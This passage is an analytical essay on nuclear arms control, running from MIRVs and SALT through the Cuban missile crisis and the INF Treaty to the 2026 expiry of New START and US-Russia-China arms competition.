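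Once the Soviet Union also had MIRVs, the two sides could agree on equal limits only by setting them high. At Vladivostok in 1974, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed that each side could have 2,400 launchers and put MIRVs on 1,320 of them. The MIRV limit was higher than the total the United States had planned in the spring of 1973, which was 1,046 missiles (550 Minuteman and 496 Poseidon submarine missiles), not counting those for the future Trident submarines.

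### Bargaining chips

A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government builds or keeps to trade away. The American ABM system, Safeguard, worked fairly well as one. In 1970 Kissinger rejected a separate ABM agreement because he wanted to keep some leverage over Soviet offensive missiles. The next spring, Soviet leaders accepted that limits on those missiles would accompany an ABM treaty.

Some people also defended MIRVs as bargaining chips. Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), calls this excuse "risible", since neither side gave up such chips during SALT. By March 1974 the United States had "nothing left to offer the Soviets", according to a telephone call between Kissinger and Schlesinger. Kissinger considered giving up a new bomber or the Trident submarine to get Soviet concessions.

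The Pentagon was more willing to give up missile defences than MIRVs. Safeguard had survived in the Senate in 1969 only through the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so the Pentagon was trading away defences it might never have got. MIRVs were cheap and they worked. They also lost much of their bargaining value once the Soviet Union had its own.

### What the 1972 agreements achieved

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, later reduced to one. It prevented a costly race in defences and left each side confident that its missiles could get through. In theory it also removed one of the main reasons for MIRVs, penetrating such defences. But the United States kept deploying MIRVs because it also wanted more warheads to match the growing Soviet missile force and to hit more targets.

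The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but allowed modernisation, as *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missiles against 1,054 American ones, and 740 submarine missiles against 656. Critics called this a surrender, but Krepon reports that the Soviet Union had been producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year. Five more years at that pace would have added 1,000 to 1,500 missiles.

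Laird later defended MIRVs on the grounds that many members of Congress had been hostile to defence spending and MIRVs were a relatively cheap way to have more warheads survive a Soviet attack. Kissinger similarly wrote in his 1983 essay that MIRVs were the only funded new offensive programme that could counter the Soviet build-up. He added that the administration had doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos.

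*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) helps explain why people judged the same agreements so differently. Some supporters of arms control want disarmament, because they think military interest groups cause wars. Others want stability, because they worry about weapons that reward a first strike. Others seek advantage, because they think aggressive states cause wars and peaceful ones should stay stronger. For this last group, it can make sense to limit the number of missiles and compete in technology instead. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement did this, and that the United States had a significant technological advantage.

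The American advantage was real but short-lived. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, counted 2,200 more American than Soviet warheads in 1972. The Soviets later added 500 warheads a year, a rate that would have closed the gap in less than five years if the United States had added none. Soviet missiles could also lift more weight, so each could eventually carry more warheads. If the United States wanted a lasting advantage, it might have done better to ban MIRVs while it was ahead.

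Maurer shows that people with different aims can still support the same treaty. Smith wanted the ABM Treaty because he thought missile defences were dangerous. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed in missile defences but feared that Congress would not pay for them, so they wanted to keep Soviet defences at a low level too. They later asked for four American sites and one Soviet site, which Nixon thought the Soviets would never accept. Supporters of missile defence did secure the right to continue research and a clause allowing either country to withdraw.

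### Kissinger's regret and the failure of START II

In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he "had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Krepon quotes the remark on Arms Control Wonk and doubts that it was candid. Kissinger may have regretted his decision, but he knew of the danger when he made it. In June 1969 a member of his staff sent him a prediction that by 1978 the Soviet Union could have 3,200 accurate warheads on 400 heavy missiles, about three for every American land-based missile. Kissinger himself described the threat to American silos in a memo to Nixon in July 1970.

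In 1979 Henry Kissinger told the Senate that if the two countries could have avoided MIRVs, "we would both be better off". His former aide William Hyland agreed that the decision to proceed with MIRVs had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced both a MIRV ban and strict ABM limits on the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to accept them. In June 1979 President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, which limited missiles with MIRVs, but the Senate never approved it.

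In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but still allowed them on submarines. The treaty was much like the plan that Nixon approved in 1973, except that both sides would give up their land-based MIRVs. Russia ratified it in 2000 on condition that the United States stay in the ABM Treaty. In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty under its withdrawal clause. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, and the ban never took effect.

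The United States later reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each while some other countries were moving toward MIRVs, as Peterson reports in *The Second Coming of MIRVs* (2016). The reduction was voluntary, and the United States has been free to put the extra warheads back since the last treaty limits on American and Russian warheads lapsed in 2026.

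## Two cases in which talks helped: Cuba in 1962 and the INF Treaty of 1987

Most of the talks described so far failed to stop the weapon or the war that mattered most. Anyone who studied only such failures would wrongly conclude that diplomacy is useless.

Suppose there are 100 dangerous rivalries. The rivals talk in 80 of them, and 20 of those end well. In the other 20 nobody talks, and only one ends well. Talks then raise the chance of success from 5% to 25%, but someone who looked only at the 79 failures would find that 60 of them, or 76%, had included talks.

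*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states, so successes are not extremely rare. But two successes can be as misleading as several failures, because the successes may have been due to force or luck rather than talks.

### Cuba: a week of letters

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, where an American-backed invasion had failed the year before. The United States already had Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey and Italy. American spy planes photographed the Cuban sites in mid-October, and several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, which he called a "quarantine".

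| October | Messages | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Kennedy writes to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and announces the blockade on television | American forces go on alert |
| 23 | Khrushchev calls the blockade illegal; Kennedy urges prudence | |
| 24 | Khrushchev rejects the blockade | The blockade begins; Soviet ships carrying weapons stop or turn back |
| 25 | Kennedy accuses the Soviet government of breaking its word | |
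| 26 | Khrushchev privately hints that he will remove the missiles if the United States promises not to invade Cuba | Work on the missile sites continues |
| 27 | Khrushchev publicly demands the removal of the Jupiters too; Kennedy offers the pledge openly and the Jupiters in secret | A missile brings down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba; another U-2 strays over Siberia; American ships force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface |
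| 28 | Khrushchev accepts by radio; Kennedy replies before the official text arrives | |

Soviet assurances had lost their value before this exchange began. Kennedy (1962), in *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, complained that he had received "the most explicit assurances" that no offensive weapons were going to Cuba. After that, further assurances alone could not have ended the crisis, because Kennedy needed the missiles removed and needed to be able to verify their removal.

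The messages also travelled slowly. Khrushchev's offer of 26 October reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 pm (9:43 am in Washington). According to a note printed with *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the full translation went to the White House at 9:15 pm, eleven and a half hours later. By the next morning Khrushchev had added his demand about Turkey, and the Americans had to guess whether he had changed his mind or lost control of his government.

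Both leaders began to publish their messages, partly because broadcasting was faster. But a public offer is harder to soften, and Khrushchev had now publicly asked for something Kennedy felt he could give only in private.

### The secret half of the deal

The Americans answered the first letter in public. On the evening of 27 October, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, also met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and dealt with the second. In the traditional story, which an essay on History News Network recounts, Kennedy suggested accepting the first letter and ignoring the second.

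Dobrynin reported the conversation that night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Robert Kennedy said that the United States was determined to get rid of the bases, by bombing them if necessary, and that the Soviet Union would then undoubtedly respond in kind somewhere in Europe. He offered to end the blockade and promised not to invade. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Robert Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty but needed four or five months and could say nothing in public, because the news would tear NATO apart. He asked for an answer the next day, adding that this was a request and not an ultimatum.

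Khrushchev therefore received a threat and a way out in the same conversation. The threat was believable because American forces were visibly preparing to attack. Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiter missiles was fairly believable too, because they were obsolete and he would lose little by giving them up. He had no strong reason to break his word later, so the commitment problem was small.

But Khrushchev had nothing in writing. When he sent a letter recording the arrangement on Turkey, Robert Kennedy gave it back, as Dobrynin reported in a telegram of 30 October. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that any Soviet reference to the assurance would have cancelled it. The secrecy still gave Khrushchev some protection, because he could have embarrassed the president by revealing the deal if the missiles had stayed. The United States quietly removed them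 in the spring of 1963, according to Atomic Archive's *Documents of the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

Accounts of the meeting differ, and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published several side by side. Robert Kennedy's 1969 memoir denies any bargain. Its editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted in 1989 that he had removed an explicit reference to a bargain from Kennedy's diary. Khrushchev recalled Robert Kennedy saying that the army might overthrow the president, but in Dobrynin's cable Kennedy says only that some generals were "itching for a fight".

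With Sorensen's cut, the public version of the crisis suggested for years that Khrushchev had simply given way to firmness. This encouraged people to draw the wrong lesson, because the two sides had in fact made a trade.

Force still mattered, because without the blockade and the threat of an air strike, Khrushchev would have had little reason to remove missiles he had just installed. But the Americans did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. If Kennedy had relied on force alone, he might have ordered an invasion that led to nuclear war.

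### What the letters did not control

The worst moments of 27 October happened outside the bargaining. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed that the United States should respond to such an attack by bombing the anti-aircraft site responsible, but Kennedy decided to wait.

The other U-2 had been sampling the air near the North Pole for traces of Soviet nuclear tests when its pilot lost his way. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went to escort it home. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, Khrushchev pointed out that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

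American destroyers, meanwhile, were dropping small depth charges to make the submarine B-59 surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow what these signals meant, but the explanation apparently never reached the crew. One officer on board later said that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo prepared, and that a senior colleague, Vasily Arkhipov, helped dissuade him. Others have disputed parts of this story. President Kennedy was certainly alarmed about the submarines. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) quotes his brother's recollection that the minutes after the president heard about the depth charges were his "time of greatest worry".

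Nobody knows how likely any of these incidents was to start a war. If each had a one-in-ten chance, independently of the others, the chance of war would have been about 27%, even with the same leaders exchanging the same letters. If each had a one-in-fifty chance, it would have been about 6%. Talks reduced this danger mainly by ending the crisis before more such incidents could happen.

### The hotline and the test ban

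On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency" (*Memorandum of Understanding*, 1963). It connected teletype machines, rather than red telephones, by cable and by a radio circuit (Smithsonian Magazine, *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*, 2013). Written messages were slower than speech but less likely to cause misunderstandings.

The hotline would have saved most of those eleven and a half hours in October 1962. It would not have helped the crew of B-59, who could not contact Moscow, because leaders can use a hotline only to address dangers they know about.

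The other result was the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963. On the last day of the crisis, Kennedy (1962) had already named a test ban as a priority in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*. The obstacle was inspection, because instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

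The negotiators agreed to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which outsiders could detect, and to allow underground tests. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but barely slowed the arms race. The United States authorised its multiple-warhead programme two years later.

### Was there a war scare in 1983?

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy American missiles in response unless talks made them unnecessary. The talks on these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) opened in 1981, but the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 after the first American missiles arrived.

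The autumn of 1983 was already tense. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. From 7 to 11 November NATO held a command exercise, Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff practised going from conventional to nuclear war. Many writers have claimed that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. If so, the situation was very close to the mutual fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

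Miles (2020, *The War Scare That Wasn't*) argues that Soviet leaders did not expect such an attack. He traces most of the claims to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky remembered urgent telegrams from Moscow, but no historian has found the one he described as a warning of preparations for a first strike. RYaN, the Soviet intelligence project that supposedly raised the alarm, was still a research programme. Its staff were arguing about which signs of attack to count, from the slaughter of livestock to full car parks in Washington, and did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986.

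Records in Eastern European archives support him. An East German report described the exercise's script beforehand and noted that the script did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. Some Soviet and allied forces did go on alert, but the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons. The Soviet Politburo met on 15 November and discussed domestic business. On 26 September, when a new Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, called it a false alarm and his superiors in Moscow agreed at once. They would probably have hesitated longer if they had expected an attack.

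On the other side, the American president's intelligence advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Most Russian archives are still closed, and retired generals may not want to admit that they panicked. But the board relied on Western sources, and Miles is more convincing than its report about what the leaders thought. His evidence is weaker on whether any local commanders were afraid. He also warns that there are so few nuclear close calls that reinterpreting one changes the whole picture.

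If he is right, diplomacy did not avert a nuclear war in 1983. But the belief that the Soviets were afraid still influenced President Reagan. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. Butterfield thought leaders could not recognize an adversary's fear in this way. Reagan may have done so partly because of exaggerated reports.

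### From Reykjavik to the treaty

Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. He and Reagan met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles, and even all nuclear weapons, within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine its new missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, to the laboratory for those ten years. Reagan refused, and they went home without an agreement.

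The two days of talks were still useful. The leaders had agreed in outline to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making this conditional on an agreement about missile defence. The negotiators could then finish a treaty on intermediate-range missiles without first settling a broader arms deal.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Treaty Archive puts the number destroyed at 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Multiple warheads had failed as bargaining chips in the 1970s, but NATO's missiles worked because Reagan was willing to give them up.

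The treaty also let each side send inspectors to the other's missile bases and station them permanently outside one factory. Soviet leaders had long refused anything like this. Egel and Vaynman (2021) explain in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the leaders wanted to protect military secrets and also feared that openness would make their own citizens doubt the Soviet system. In the mid-1980s, the leaders changed their view of how much secrecy they needed.

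The Americans had asked for the right to inspect any suspicious site, but they dropped the demand when the Soviets seemed ready to accept it, because American agencies and companies did not want Soviet inspectors on their premises.

The transparency–security trade-off was milder for the INF Treaty than it had been in 1946. Because the treaty banned the missiles completely, inspectors did not have to count them, and finding a single one would prove a violation. Hiding a few missiles would also have gained a cheater little, because both sides had thousands of longer-range warheads that could hit the same targets.

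### Costly reassurance

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) explains how a state can use costly signals to win the trust of a rival that has good reason to doubt it. A concession works as such a signal only if it is the right size and hurts a greedy state more than a peaceful one.

Suppose that a peaceful state loses 3 points by scrapping a missile force, while a greedy state loses 8 because only it meant to use the missiles for threats. Being trusted is worth 5 points to the peaceful state and 6 to the greedy one, which could exploit the trust.

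| Share of the force scrapped | Peaceful state's net gain | Greedy state's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 4 | 3.3 |
| All | 2 | −2 |
| All, plus as much again in other arms | −1 | −10 |

These gains assume that the rival is convinced. Both kinds of state would scrap a third of their force, so the rival could not tell from that step whether a state is peaceful. Only a peaceful state would scrap the whole force, but even a peaceful state would lose too much by making the largest concession.

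An imperfect signal can still be informative. Suppose the rival initially believes there is a 40% chance that the state is peaceful. Suppose also that every peaceful state would scrap its missiles, and that one greedy state in four would do so too, perhaps because the missiles are obsolete. Once the state scraps its missiles, the rival should raise its estimate to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25), or about 73%.

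The Soviet steps of these years fit the theory unevenly.

| Step | Could a hostile government have afforded it? |
|---|---|
| Halt to nuclear tests, August 1985 | Easily. It could resume testing at any time, and the Soviet Union did so in 1987 |
| INF Treaty, December 1987 | Perhaps. It gave up more missiles than the United States and let inspectors in, but kept other missiles with the same targets |
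| Withdrawal from Afghanistan, 1988–89 | Perhaps. It gave up a conquest, but the war was going badly |
| Withdrawal of tank divisions from Eastern Europe, announced December 1988 | Hardly. It would have needed them to invade the West |
| No intervention against the revolutions of 1989 | Hardly. It lost the territory from which it would have attacked |

The INF Treaty was therefore a good signal but not the strongest. It seems to have been enough for Reagan, who said in Moscow in 1988 that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. His successor, George H. W. Bush, paused to review policy in 1989, and his doubts faded mainly after the later steps.

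Gorbachev made the cuts partly because the Soviet economy could no longer support the forces involved, which makes the concessions weaker evidence of peaceful motives. They are still some evidence, because a government that wanted to keep the option of invading could have saved money elsewhere. Withdrawing the tanks also made an attack harder, whatever the reason for doing so.

### Doubt as an opening

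Kydd explains how trust grows, while Vaynman argues that adversaries often sign agreements before they have much of it. When a rival's politics are stable, a government is usually sure of what it is dealing with. A new leader or public unrest in the rival state makes the government less sure, and so more willing to try a formal agreement.

This can happen in two ways. A government that had trusted its rival informally "hedges" with a written agreement and light monitoring. A government that had refused any deal because it expected cheating "risks" an agreement with intrusive inspection. An example with invented numbers shows why. Informal restraint is worth 8 if the rival is honest and −12 if it cheats. An agreement with light monitoring is worth 7 or −7, and one with intrusive inspection is worth 6 or −4. No cooperation is worth 0.

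| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Light reporting | Intrusive inspection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | Informal restraint |
| 20% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | Light reporting |
| 50% | −2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Intrusive inspection |
| 90% | −10.0 | −5.6 | −3.0 | No cooperation |

A government that moves from 90% to 50% has not come to trust its rival. It merely thinks that inspection is now worth trying.

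Vaynman uses the INF Treaty as an example of the second path. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal. She thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible. In the abstract of her 2014 dissertation, also called *Enemies in Agreement*, she reports that leadership changes and unrest made agreements more likely between 1816 and 2007.

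The INF Treaty is not a clean test of Vaynman's argument, because Gorbachev really did differ from earlier Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union had also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984 without reaching an agreement, and a new prime minister in Tokyo in October 1941 did not help the talks with Washington. These cases don't refute Vaynman, who claims only that political change makes agreement more likely. Her argument can also be reconciled with Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which doubt causes arms races. In their model, doubt undermines restraint between states that mostly want it, whereas on her second path a state is nearly certain that its rival will cheat, and doubt makes it less sure.

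Egel and Vaynman conclude that agreements do not require good relations. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a period of détente in 1972, but not when they negotiated the INF Treaty. They reached that treaty even though the Soviet Union was cheating on the ABM Treaty by building a prohibited radar. The conclusion holds for starting talks, but less clearly for finishing them. The INF talks began when relations were bad and stopped when relations were at their worst, and the two sides signed only after relations had begun to improve.

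### The conditions that were present

| | Cuba, 1962 | INF, 1981–1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a week after the blockade was announced, but no war plan required either side to attack by a fixed date | Six years, with a break of almost 16 months |
| Something to trade | Missiles in Cuba for a pledge and the missiles in Turkey | Soviet missiles for American ones |
| Acceptable inspection | Spy planes, and missiles left uncovered on the decks of departing ships | Inspectors at listed bases and one factory on each side |
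| Leaders able to deliver | Kennedy, by keeping half the deal secret; Khrushchev, over Cuban objections | Gorbachev, and Reagan with a Senate vote of 93 to 5 |

Kennedy had created some of the time for talks himself by choosing a blockade instead of an air strike, which would have killed Soviet soldiers and left Khrushchev to decide how to retaliate. Under the blockade, Khrushchev had to decide whether to turn his ships around.

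Delivering the deal was harder for Khrushchev than for Kennedy. He could not mention the Jupiters, so he seemed to have retreated in return for only a promise, and his colleagues held the affair against him when they removed him two years later. Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, learned of the agreement from the news and refused to admit inspectors, so the Americans had to count the missiles at sea. Castro could not keep the missiles, however, because they belonged to the Soviet Union. In 1987 the Soviets wanted the American warheads removed from some older missiles that West Germany owned, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed this obstacle to the treaty by offering to scrap the missiles.

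## The end of New START and the three-way nuclear competition, 2021–2026

The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. The only remaining treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals was New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed in 2010. It expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing replaced it. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied. American officials no longer wanted limits that applied only to the United States and Russia while China was quickly expanding its arsenal.

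### How the treaty came apart

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers, according to the defence news site TWZ. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the limit on non-deployed launchers was meant to keep either country from quickly expanding its deployed force.

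Each side could also carry out 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which a satellite cannot do.

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2021 Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed, according to ThePrint. Russia invaded Ukraine a year later, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though he promised to keep to its numerical limits. He objected to admitting American inspectors to bomber bases that Ukraine had recently attacked with what he claimed was Western help. Putin had other reasons to put pressure on Washington, but he also faced a real transparency–security trade-off, because the United States was giving Ukraine intelligence as well as weapons.

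On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States informally keep to New START's central limits for one more year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but the Russian foreign ministry was still waiting for a formal answer on the day before the treaty expired (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

The offer would not have brought back the inspectors, which mattered because both countries had stored warheads they could "upload" onto missiles already in service. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could add hundreds. The US Air Force was also ready to add warheads to its land-based missiles if the president ordered it, though TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable* adds that the time and cost were unclear. Without inspectors, each side would have had trouble telling whether the other had begun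 adding warheads.

### The reported understanding in Abu Dhabi

On the day New START expired, American and Russian negotiators were in Abu Dhabi for talks on Ukraine. Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that they had also discussed the treaty. Despite the headline, the article described the two sides only as "closing in on a deal". One source said the two sides would observe the limits for at least six months while they negotiated a new treaty. An American official said they had agreed "to operate in good faith", and another said the deal would have to be a "handshake" because the law did not permit an extension. Two sources cautioned that both presidents still had to approve the plan.

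Neither president did so in public. Trump's press secretary said she was not aware of any such deal, and Trump wrote that nuclear experts should work on a new treaty "rather than extend" the old one. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed an understanding that both sides would act responsibly and start talks as soon as possible. But when reporters asked him about informally keeping the limits, he called that "hard to imagine" (Fortune, 2026).

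On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia was still observing the limits and would do so "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He said he had reason to believe the Americans would observe them too. He did not present this unilateral promise as part of a deal.

The negotiators therefore probably reached a tentative understanding that their presidents never adopted. The promised talks did not follow either. Later in the year the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote in *Sit Down, Troika!* that since 5 February the two countries had had no arms control treaties, no tacit understandings and no negotiations on new ones, for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war remained in force, but they did not limit weapons.

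Lavrov's promise fits a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it, so both countries could still have kept to the old limits without an agreement. In May the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still described exceeding the limits as something Russia might decide to do. But each side's restraint depends on its guess about warheads it cannot see, and the Federation of American Scientists expected both to fall back on mistrust and worst-case planning.

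### Why no ratio suits all three

Two countries that both want equality can agree to hold the same number of nuclear weapons, but three may be unable to, even if none of them wants to be ahead of any single rival.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and Russia each have 1,500 warheads and China has 500. American planners worry about fighting Russia and China at the same time, so they want as many warheads as the two have together, or 2,000. Russia wants to equal the United States, so it also builds up to 2,000. The United States now needs 2,500. Each round adds 500 warheads to both forces, even if China never builds another one. If China also wants to equal the United States, then once it has caught up, all three forces double every round.

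| Round | China stays at 500 | China also matches the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States and Russia 2,000 each | All three 2,000 each |
| 2 | United States and Russia 2,500 each | All three 4,000 each |
| 3 | United States and Russia 3,000 each | All three 8,000 each |

More generally, suppose Russia insists on a share *a* of the American total and China on a share *b*. The United States can match them both together only if

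a + b ≤ 1.

For the United States to match Russia and China combined, their limits must add up to no more than its own. That would work if Russia accepted 70% of the American total and China 30%, but Moscow has treated equality with the United States as a basic aim since the 1960s. If Russia insists on equality, China would have to give up its nuclear weapons. If all three countries have equal limits, the United States faces twice as many weapons as it is allowed.

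British and French weapons make this harder. The two countries together have about 500 warheads, which Russia wants to count on the American side. In the example, Russia would then want 2,000 warheads against America's 1,500. The United States would in turn want 2,500, and each later round would add 1,000 to both forces.

As Jervis argued, security usually doesn't depend on matching the other side's numbers when each state can retaliate after an attack. The reasoning above assumes that it does. If the United States needed 300 surviving warheads to deter Russia and another 300 to deter China, it would need 600 in total whether they had 2,000 warheads or 4,000, as long as its submarines stayed hidden. All three countries could then meet their needs at the same time.

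The United States would need more warheads if its planners also wanted to destroy enemy missiles before launch. At two warheads per silo, 100 new Chinese silos would require 200 more American warheads. Much of the disagreement about a larger American arsenal is therefore about its purpose.

Missile defence creates a similar problem for China. Suppose a first strike destroys 80% of a country's warheads, and the attacker's defences then stop 100 of the survivors when they are fired back. A country that began with 1,500 warheads could still land 200, while one that began with 600 could land only 20. The country with the smaller force therefore has more reason to expand it. This helps explain why China objects to the Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. In May 2026, China and Russia jointly called it a threat to strategic stability, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold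 the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

### What each government wants

The table's rough totals include both deployed and stored weapons. The first three come from Pentagon estimates in the Associated Press's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026).

| | Warheads | Position on a new treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Over 5,000 | Include China, and count all Russian nuclear weapons |
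| Russia | Over 5,000 | Count British and French weapons too |
| China | Over 600 | The United States and Russia must cut first |
| Britain and France | About 500 together | Reluctant to take part |

American officials had several complaints about New START. The treaty did not cover tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and which Russia has in much greater numbers than the United States. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called this omission an "intolerable disadvantage". He also wanted to cover Russia's new kinds of strategic weapons and address the growth of China's arsenal. Trump said Russia was "grossly" violating the treaty.

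These objections are reasonable against keeping New START for another fifteen years, but weaker against a one-year freeze, because letting the limits lapse did not remove any Russian tactical weapons or slow China's buildup. The United States could not have added warheads during a freeze, but it would have lost little if adding many takes longer than a year. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead if both sides began loading more warheads onto their existing missiles.

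The Deep Cuts Commission's *After the New START treaty* recommended that the American and Russian presidents commit to the treaty's numerical limits while they negotiated a successor, which was close to what Putin had offered. A freeze might have kept the two countries' arsenals steady while diplomats worked on the three-way competition with China, which a freeze alone would not have settled.

China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, said on 6 February that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". He said the United States and Russia had "special and primary responsibilities" to make the first cuts, and he urged Washington to accept the Russian freeze.

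Washington and Beijing each stress the figures that support their case. The Pentagon thinks China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Kurdistan24's *Trump Says Xi Responded ‘Very Positively’ to Potential U.S.-China-Russia Nuclear Deal*. China has recently added about 100 a year, according to Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*. At that rate, it would need another 44 years to reach 5,000 warheads, but only about ten to reach 1,550, New START's limit on deployed warheads. The second comparison overstates China's strength because China keeps most of its warheads in storage.

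A limit near today's numbers would keep China's arsenal smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Soviet Union refused a freeze on missile numbers in 1964 because it would have locked in the same kind of inferiority. Inspections would also be riskier for China than for the other two, because a small force is safer when an attacker does not know which silos hold missiles, and inspections would reveal this.

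The American position was not entirely consistent. In January Trump told the New York Times that he would make a deal with Russia without China. After New START expired, the State Department official Christopher Yeaw said that the United States had proposed talks among several countries. If the United States insists on including China, and China insists that the others cut first, China can block any limit on Russian weapons by refusing to join the talks.

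### From Beijing to Shenzhen

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he proposed that the United States, Russia and China cap their warheads, and he told reporters he had received "a very positive response" from President Xi Jinping. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that few details of the plan were available. Less than a week after the state banquet for Trump, Xi received Putin, and in a joint statement the two leaders called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for New START.

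Putin said on 1 October that Russia was ready to return to talks with the United States. On 20 October Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said there was still no two-way dialogue (Vedomosti, 2026).

The three presidents met together for the first time on 19 November, at a Pacific trade summit in Shenzhen, China. The first three points of their joint statement concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel and the powers of international courts. In the fourth and last, they repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. According to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, the White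 House published the same commitments.

The declaration does not mention limits on weapons, a date for the talks or the officials who would conduct them. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis, but the declaration created neither. Trump had hoped for talks on "denuclearisation", but after the meeting he conceded that "once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them".

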